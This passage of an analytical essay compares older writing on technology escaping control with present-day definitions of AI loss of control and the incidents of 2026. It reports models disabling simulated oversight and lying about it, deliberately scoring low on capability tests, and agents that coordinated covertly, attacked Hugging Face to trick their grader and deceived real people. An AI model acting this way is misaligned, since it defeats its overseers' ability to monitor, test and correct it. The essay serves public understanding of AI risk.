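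Brown and Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, compared Joy's essay with the nuclear forecasts of the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a small reactor in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. Brown and Duguid thought both kinds of forecast ignored how a society changes a technology while adopting it.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Joy's robots, like Good's machines, could get out of control quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process in which no machine has to rebel or even improve suddenly.

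Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well. They think this is partly because people deliberately influence these institutions, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because the institutions cannot function without people. In the United States, for example, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives even a dictator some reason to educate them and keep them alive.

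AI could remove a government's financial reason to listen to its citizens. Suppose a government gets $90 of every $100 of its revenue from people's work. If a tenth of those people strike, it loses $9. If AI companies later provide $95 of every $100, the same strike costs the government 50 cents. The citizens still have the right to strike, but the government has much less reason to respond.

A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike handing decisions to AI have to do it. Young people then have less reason to learn skills that machines may soon take over, which makes the machines harder to do without. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious safeguard, using one institution to correct another, may only move the problem to the second institution. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone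 an income, people rely on the state instead of employers, and the state doesn't need them in return.

In the milder version of this future, people are rich but decide very little. In the worse version, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

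The theory is hard to test, because no government has ever managed without people. Oil states come closest. Several Arab monarchies pay for most of their spending with oil, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth generally goes with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and in 2011 reported no such effect. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the government's dependence on its people that helped to create them, although Norway still needs its people to work.

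Pensioners are a more familiar counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments are often afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. But younger voters expect to be old one day, and humans run the government and count the votes. Nobody knows how long voting would protect people without those two conditions.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers that appeared seven months later, includes a flowchart of this process, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford basic needs. The flowchart is easier to follow than the original argument, but it leaves out the claim that redistribution could make the political problem worse.

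In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that people in such scenarios hardly fight back and that every feedback makes matters worse, whereas real societies also produce opposition. He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what happens. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, people who expect AI to make them powerless might provoke a political crisis long before any machine could do so. He calls this a "social singularity".

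His complaint is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But they say much less about strikes, revolts or bans than about the pressures against such resistance. The disagreement is largely about timing. As in David Collingridge's dilemma, people have the most power to resist at the start, when they have the least evidence that they need to.

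### Ellul and Winner at second hand

Jedlička also criticizes these scenarios for technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He cites Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* on this point, so Winner does appear in the debate on AI, though mainly as an authority on the view that Jedlička rejects.

The scenarios do resemble some older criticism of technology. Jacques Ellul argued that the search for efficiency had escaped human direction. Winner described people adjusting their ends to suit the available means, and an economy reorganised around the needs of AI would be an extreme example. But Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Ellul, Winner, Mumford, Wiener, Good or Joy. They do cite one famous 1960s book on technology, Marshall McLuhan's *The Gutenberg Galaxy*, as a source on printing. They credit the economist Robin Hanson when they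 discuss "cultural drift", so their use of "drift" is not evidence that they had read Winner, who used the word for change that comes from many separate innovations and that nobody chose as a whole.

Kulveit and colleagues are indirectly connected to the older critics by one citation, a 2015 article on technological determinism by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later founded a research centre on the governance of AI. Dafoe was contributing to the debate that Ellul and Winner had helped to start, but Kulveit and colleagues cite him for his point that economic and military competition limits people's choices in the long run, even if everyone is free to ignore it for a while. Judging by their citations, they reached their view largely independently of the older critics.

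Ellul is also connected to Joy through Kaczynski, who had read Ellul closely. The political theorist Sean Fleming has traced part of Kaczynski's manifesto to Ellul's work. The passage that troubled Joy, in which humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it could no longer refuse their decisions, therefore draws to some extent on Ellul, whom Joy never named. Ellul is not responsible for Kaczynski's crimes, but the connection may have made other writers on AI less willing to cite this tradition.

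Some closer anticipations of *Gradual Disempowerment* came from people who were not critics of technology. In 1986 Drexler wrote that states had always needed people as workers, and that advanced technology would make them unnecessary. Vinge paraphrased this in 1993 as the idea that governments might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". Moravec, in the book Joy read, expected robot industries to push the price of energy and space beyond human reach. Samuel Butler had offered the reassurance in 1863 that machines would need people, and the new argument concerns what happens when they no longer do. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites none of these four. It does cite Hanson, who debated with Vinge on the Extropians list, so some of these ideas may have reached the paper through him, but without more evidence we can only say that the arguments are similar.

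### Were they prophets?

Readers often call passages like these prophetic. Vinge imagined that the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers, who would protest that they "were just tweaking some parameters". This now sounds much like the training of neural networks, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers called parameters. But in the same paper he suggested that human teams using the internet might reach the singularity first, and few people quote that. A generous reader could count this as a correct prediction too, since companies trained their AI models on text from the internet.

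A writer who makes enough predictions will get some right by luck. If forty predictions each have a one-in-ten chance of coming true, four will do so on average, and the chance that at least one will is over 98%. Someone who quotes only those four makes the writer look like a seer. It is fairer to count every forecast that has a date:

| Forecast | Due by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1962): ultraintelligent machine | 1978 | Missed |
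| Good (1965): the same, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge: means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed |
| Vinge: would be surprised if it came later than this | 2030 | Open |
| Joy: mature and very lucrative molecular electronics | 2010 | Missed |
| Joy: breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely" | 2020 | Missed |
| Joy: computers a million times as powerful as in 2000 | 2030 | Open |

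All five forecasts whose dates have passed set those dates too early. Seven forecasts by three men are a small sample, and Good's two are the same forecast with a later date, but they don't suggest that these writers had unusual foresight. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did somewhat better in the larger review of the hundred inventions they forecast.

None of these writers expected companies to train capable AI on a vast amount of ordinary human writing and then sell it to the public by subscription. Good wanted a single machine under the United Nations, and Wiener was thinking mainly of governments and factory owners.

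Many of Wiener's prophecies had no date, so Freethink's conclusion that they did not come true is too simple. An undated warning can never be proved wrong, so it deserves little credit as a forecast when something like it happens. Wiener also made conditional arguments, such as the claim that a machine with a bad scoring rule will pursue a high score at the expense of everything else. People can test that claim by building such a machine, without knowing when Wiener expected it to happen. His work on goals is better judged by such tests than by whether he predicted the present.

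Sceptics also benefit from selective memory. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked chess programs for playing poorly, and two years later a chess program beat him. His admirers more often recall his argument that early AI researchers had underestimated how hard it would be to give machines common sense, which proved right over the following decades.

Vinge acknowledged that he might be wrong. If brains were far more powerful than most experts thought, he wrote, improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and no runaway would follow. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly in about 2005, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and computing power kept growing. By then Vinge had become more cautious. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought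 it the most likely non-catastrophic future and still listed Good's paper.

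## What present-day analyses of losing control do differently

Vernor Vinge, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener could write about losing control of machines without agreeing on what the phrase meant. Governments now need a shared definition because some require AI companies to assess the risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most prominent one. The report is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations.

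### A definition for governments

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. General-purpose systems, such as chatbots, can do many different kinds of task. The definition in the 2025 edition of their report required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the 2025 definition alongside one from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which covers the risk of people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

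If a model spent an afternoon blocking its owners' attempts to switch it off, and they then easily regained control, the incident would meet the European definition of loss of control but not the one in the 2026 review. The European definition covers failures to steer or stop a technology but not failures to foresee its effects, the kind of failure that most worried critics of pesticides and cars.

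*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plans on the difference between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible". A government can prepare for a costly recovery, for example by deciding in advance who may disconnect a data centre, but only prevention helps if recovery is impossible. During an emergency, officials may not know which kind they face.

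Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, for instance by deceiving their supervisors, carrying out long plans or copying themselves to other computers. They must also tend to use these capabilities harmfully. Finally, people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what the AI can access and is permitted to do.

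The three conditions aren't independent. A more capable system is also more useful, so companies have more reason to give it access to important things. The chance of all three therefore isn't simply the product of their separate chances, which would be 12.5% if each were 50%.

The older and newer ways of thinking differ on five points:

| | 1960s to 1980s | Now |
|---|---|---|
| **What escapes** | Any powerful technology, including weapons, pesticides and machines | General-purpose AI systems |
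| **How** | Delay, complexity, speed or self-improvement | Mainly AI systems that evade or disable oversight |
| **Evidence** | Analogies, trends and accidents with other technologies | Experiments and incidents involving AI itself |
| **Probability** | Usually none, or an intuition such as Kahn's five to one | Estimates that vary enormously |
| **Remedy** | Restraint, reversible choices, assessment in advance | Testing, capability thresholds, safeguards and short pauses |

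### Learning the wrong goal

Bengio and colleagues concentrate on systems that actively work against control, whereas most of the older accounts describe technologies, such as DDT, that did not. They think this behavior becomes more likely if a system is "misaligned", meaning that it tends to behave in ways its developers, its users or society did not intend.

Designers can cause misalignment by rewarding the wrong thing, as Wiener warned. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model learned from people's ratings of its answers. It got better at convincing the raters that its answers were correct, but its accuracy did not improve.

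A model can also learn the wrong goal from a well-chosen reward. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The researchers were sure of their purpose, as Wiener had advised, but the agent had learned a different goal that earned the same reward during training.

Bengio and colleagues define each dangerous capability by a system's observable behavior. They don't assume that the system has experiences or intentions in the human sense, so Arthur Samuel's old objection that a machine has no will does little to weaken their analysis.

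### From analogy to experiment

Researchers can now test some of the relevant behaviour directly, whereas Good had no ultraintelligent machine to study and Samuel Butler argued from steam engines. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", for example, some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about doing so. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

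The first experiment included an instruction to succeed at all costs, which tends to encourage bad behaviour, so it is better evidence of what models can do than of what they usually do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions more broadly that such experiments concern separate capabilities and do not show that any current system could cause a full loss of control. Bengio and colleagues likewise concluded in February 2026 that existing systems posed no immediate risk of losing control, partly because agents could not work on their own for long enough.

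AI is also harder to test than a pesticide because leading models can often recognise a test. While answering questions in one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning about whether the task was meant to find out if it would deliberately do badly. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in use, and developers could miss a dangerous capability until customers have the model.

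### The attack on Hugging Face

More worrying evidence came in July 2026, when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had been testing them on cybersecurity problems, some impossible to solve. OpenAI meant about 1,200 of the agents to work in isolation, but they found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

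OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described an attempt to steal the solutions to a test. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) gives a more complicated explanation, that the agents carried out the attack because they were trying to learn how to trick the automated system that judged their answers. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they were trying to get a good score, like the machine in Wiener's war game.

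OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time, but for two months nobody there realised what the agents were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. During that time OpenAI's control was theoretical, like that of Wiener's factory owner, who could stop his machines but did not know he should.

The attack was still not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI contained the agents once it traced the attack to its own systems, and they had no lasting way to prevent this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of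 billions of dollars of damage. That would certainly count as "extremely costly". His forecast has a deadline, so people will be able to check by September 2027 whether it was too pessimistic.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure describes how far the incident went towards a takeover, not how probable one is. It also doesn't indicate how difficult the rest would be, and breaking into one company is much easier than keeping control of computers whose owners are trying to take them back.

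The investigation has weaknesses. OpenAI set its terms, limited it to the week of the attack and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking. Joseph Weizenbaum worried in the 1970s about programs that nobody understood, and METR had to use one such program to analyse the others. The Indian Express quotes Hjalmar Wijk of METR as saying that the model was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

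### Ten runs out of 122

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking skills. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had gone unnoticed since 25 July.

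AISI wrote in its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The agents therefore had not broken out of anything, and the incident is weak evidence that AI can escape from confinement.

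The test is better evidence about how agents behave when they have the opportunity. Some agents contacted real people with malicious files, and one kept up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so. Such actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the seven models differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, and the other five models took none.

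In both incidents, people eventually discovered what had happened and stopped it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades such events by severity, and neither incident came close to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log all such events and investigate the most serious, as airlines do after a near miss.

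### Has the intelligence explosion begun?

In September, Amodei gave a second reason for alarm, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He added that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. This is Good's intelligence explosion, or at least its beginning. That month, however, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI.

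These statements are compatible, because AI can do much of a laboratory's work without doubling the pace of its research. If writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 64% of the original time, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the code took no time, research would go less than 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

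Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also requires more than a single speed-up. A tool that makes a laboratory 1.6 times as fast, and keeps it at that speed, is useful but doesn't create an explosion.

In October Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight kinds of computation, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again, with nobody intervening between rounds. Some of its designs were at least ten times better than published ones. This is a closed loop of the kind Good imagined, except that it improved the circuits, not the model. Such loops work best when a computer can score each attempt quickly, but testing a new training method may take weeks of expensive computing.

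AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, but the public evidence doesn't show that this speedup is self-reinforcing. Most of that evidence comes from AI companies, which can measure their own research better than anyone else but have reasons to make their products look powerful.

### How likely is it?

Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control. They report that some experts consider it implausible, while others think even human extinction is a plausible result. These experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

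In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. When they asked other researchers how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%. But the second scenario is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Many of the answers evidently depend on the wording of the question.

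These estimates are no better founded than Kahn's, though there are many more of them. Amodei avoids numbers. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend on how carefully companies build AI, rather than being fixed odds, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work has solved most of the problems with today's models, but he does not think the same approach is enough for superintelligence.

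Amodei is right that the risk depends on people's choices, but there may be no available choice that makes it small. The risk of a reactor accident also depends on the operators, and Charles Perrow thought it would remain unacceptable however well they did their jobs.

### Thresholds and safety cases

Jonas wanted people to act on the worse forecast, while Collingridge wanted them to choose technologies they could change later. AI companies mostly use a more specific rule, deciding in advance which safeguards a model with a certain dangerous capability needs before they train it further, use it or sell it. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents setting out such rules.

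A capability threshold is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because a company can use it to decide when to act without predicting every effect. But the threshold has to be in the right place, and Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to know when a model is likely enough to undermine control. The companies also set their own thresholds and can change them.

A developer may support its decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method comes from older industries. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain began to require a safety case from every offshore operator.

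The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it can't do serious harm even if it tries. This stops being true as models improve, and it may already be hard to establish if a model can recognise when it is being tested. The developer must then show that its safeguards would work against a model that was trying to get round them. An oil company has an easier task because it must guard against fire and human error, but its platform can't behave differently when it is being inspected.

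In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that was always choosing between 20 equally likely next words would have a perplexity of 20.

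OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text rather than how dangerous it is, so two models might score equally well even if only one has learned to deceive its supervisors.

### The pauses of 2026

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic's pause did not follow an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company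 wanted better alignment and security for the model first. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Smaller research projects have continued during the delay and will make up for part of it (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer, and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

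After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to develop more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the wait as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement.

Amodei wants the law to go further, because one careless company could put everybody at risk. His September essay also linked to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter with the same aim of slowing down without stopping. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposals, which include an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Regulators could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and outside inspectors would work inside every leading company. An agency would decide which capabilities required better safeguards, though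 Amodei suggested no specific thresholds.

Biologists paused recombinant DNA research together in 1974, whereas each AI company has so far paused alone while its rivals carried on. AI companies that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, since they are competitors jointly restricting their output. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

### Too slow, or not slow enough

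UA.News collects several objections to the proposals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The journalist Reed Albergotti thinks a slowdown would suit the leading companies because each new model costs much more than the last. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, sees no need to slow down.

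The economist Alex Tabarrok answers the first objection by arguing that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, while the argument about AI is loud and public. Amodei would also apply the rules only to the leading developers, though he left it to a regulator to decide which developers those are. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but legislators should check for themselves who would have to comply.

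A different group thinks the companies are doing far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, while Amodei proposes to go very slightly slower. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a critical level. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 84 days.

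Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. On Häggström's assumption, the voluntary rule falls well short of that, while the legal one would provide 360 to 540 days. Even this overstates the delay, because a company could keep working with its older models during each wait. The voluntary rule matters mainly as a demonstration that a company can follow such a rule.

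Amodei still opposes stopping AI development entirely. He thinks authoritarian states would get ahead, people would lose enormous benefits, and companies can build AI safely. He also thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. A slowdown helps only if people know how to use the extra time, and he would use it to improve alignment, security, testing and methods for seeing what happens inside a model. This is sensible advice, but a company could give the same reason every year for not stopping yet.

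### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this way of thinking. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world over decades, because inventing a method takes much less time than reorganising hospitals, factories and offices around it. Brown and Duguid made a similar objection to Bill Joy. (Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed to the 2026 review, so its account of expert disagreement is not the work of one side.)

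Present-day analyses separate what a system can do from how much power it has. A clever program with no access to money, machinery or other computers can't do much, and people decide what access to give it. Companies also have good reasons not to put an unreliable system in charge of anything important. Before a machine could run a factory, it would have to handle many smaller jobs, and a machine that took every instruction disastrously literally would fail at those.

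Narayanan and Kapoor think engineers can keep AI safe without relying on a model to have the right goals, by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it down. Banks similarly guard against dishonest employees without having to make every employee honest. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, and they distrust policies that concentrate AI in a few companies, because a single failure could then do more damage. They also doubt that anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is good enough to justify drastic measures.

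Both incidents of July 2026 give them some support. People had given AISI's agents internet access, and ordinary precautions might have prevented much of what followed. The incidents also did little damage, as one would expect if people learn from a technology's failures how to use it better.

But the Hugging Face attack is also a problem for their argument, which relies on people trying out AI cautiously and learning from small failures before giving it more power. OpenAI, one of the world's most experienced AI companies, meant to isolate its agents and didn't notice for two months that it had failed to. The attack also didn't depend on hospitals or factories adopting AI. If AI becomes dangerous first in the laboratories that build it, its slow spread through the rest of the economy offers less protection than they expect.

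Their view remains more plausible for most uses of AI than for those few laboratories. It would seem much less plausible if incidents kept getting more serious despite better precautions.

### Whose control?

The newer definition is useful because it is narrow enough for investigators to judge whether an incident meets it. Nobody could do that with the claim that technology in general had got out of hand. But the newer definition also excludes many of the older worries.

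The 2025 edition of the review covered environmental damage, bias, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition leaves these to other bodies to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI. It therefore excludes carbon dioxide from power stations that supply data centres, although von Neumann thought in 1955 that carbon dioxide might already be warming the world.

Bengio and colleagues also exclude "passive" loss of control from their main discussion, though they cover some of it under human autonomy. In passive loss of control, people come to depend on AI for so many decisions that they stop making those decisions themselves, as in gradual disempowerment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes this in its definition of loss of control, which seems better because a government that couldn't run its economy without AI would find it extremely costly to take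 back control, even if no machine had ever resisted.

The phrase "anyone's control" also leaves out who has control. By this definition, nothing has been lost if a single company has perfect control over a superintelligent system, though the rest of humanity might disagree. Bell wanted society as a whole to choose between possible futures, and a definition that covers only whether someone is in control doesn't address that.

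The question became more pressing in November 2026. Lotz describes her colleague Madison Mills's reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Amodei rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. OpenAI says it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by creating it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz doubts that any company knows how to build superintelligence and keep control of it. Not building it is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad as one.

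It would be hard to say whether deliberately handing over control counts as losing it. A country that knows what it is giving up and can change its mind has made a choice, though others may think it a terrible one. If it can't change its mind, later generations will have lost control without agreeing to give it up. If a few companies made the choice, the same would be true of most people alive at the time.
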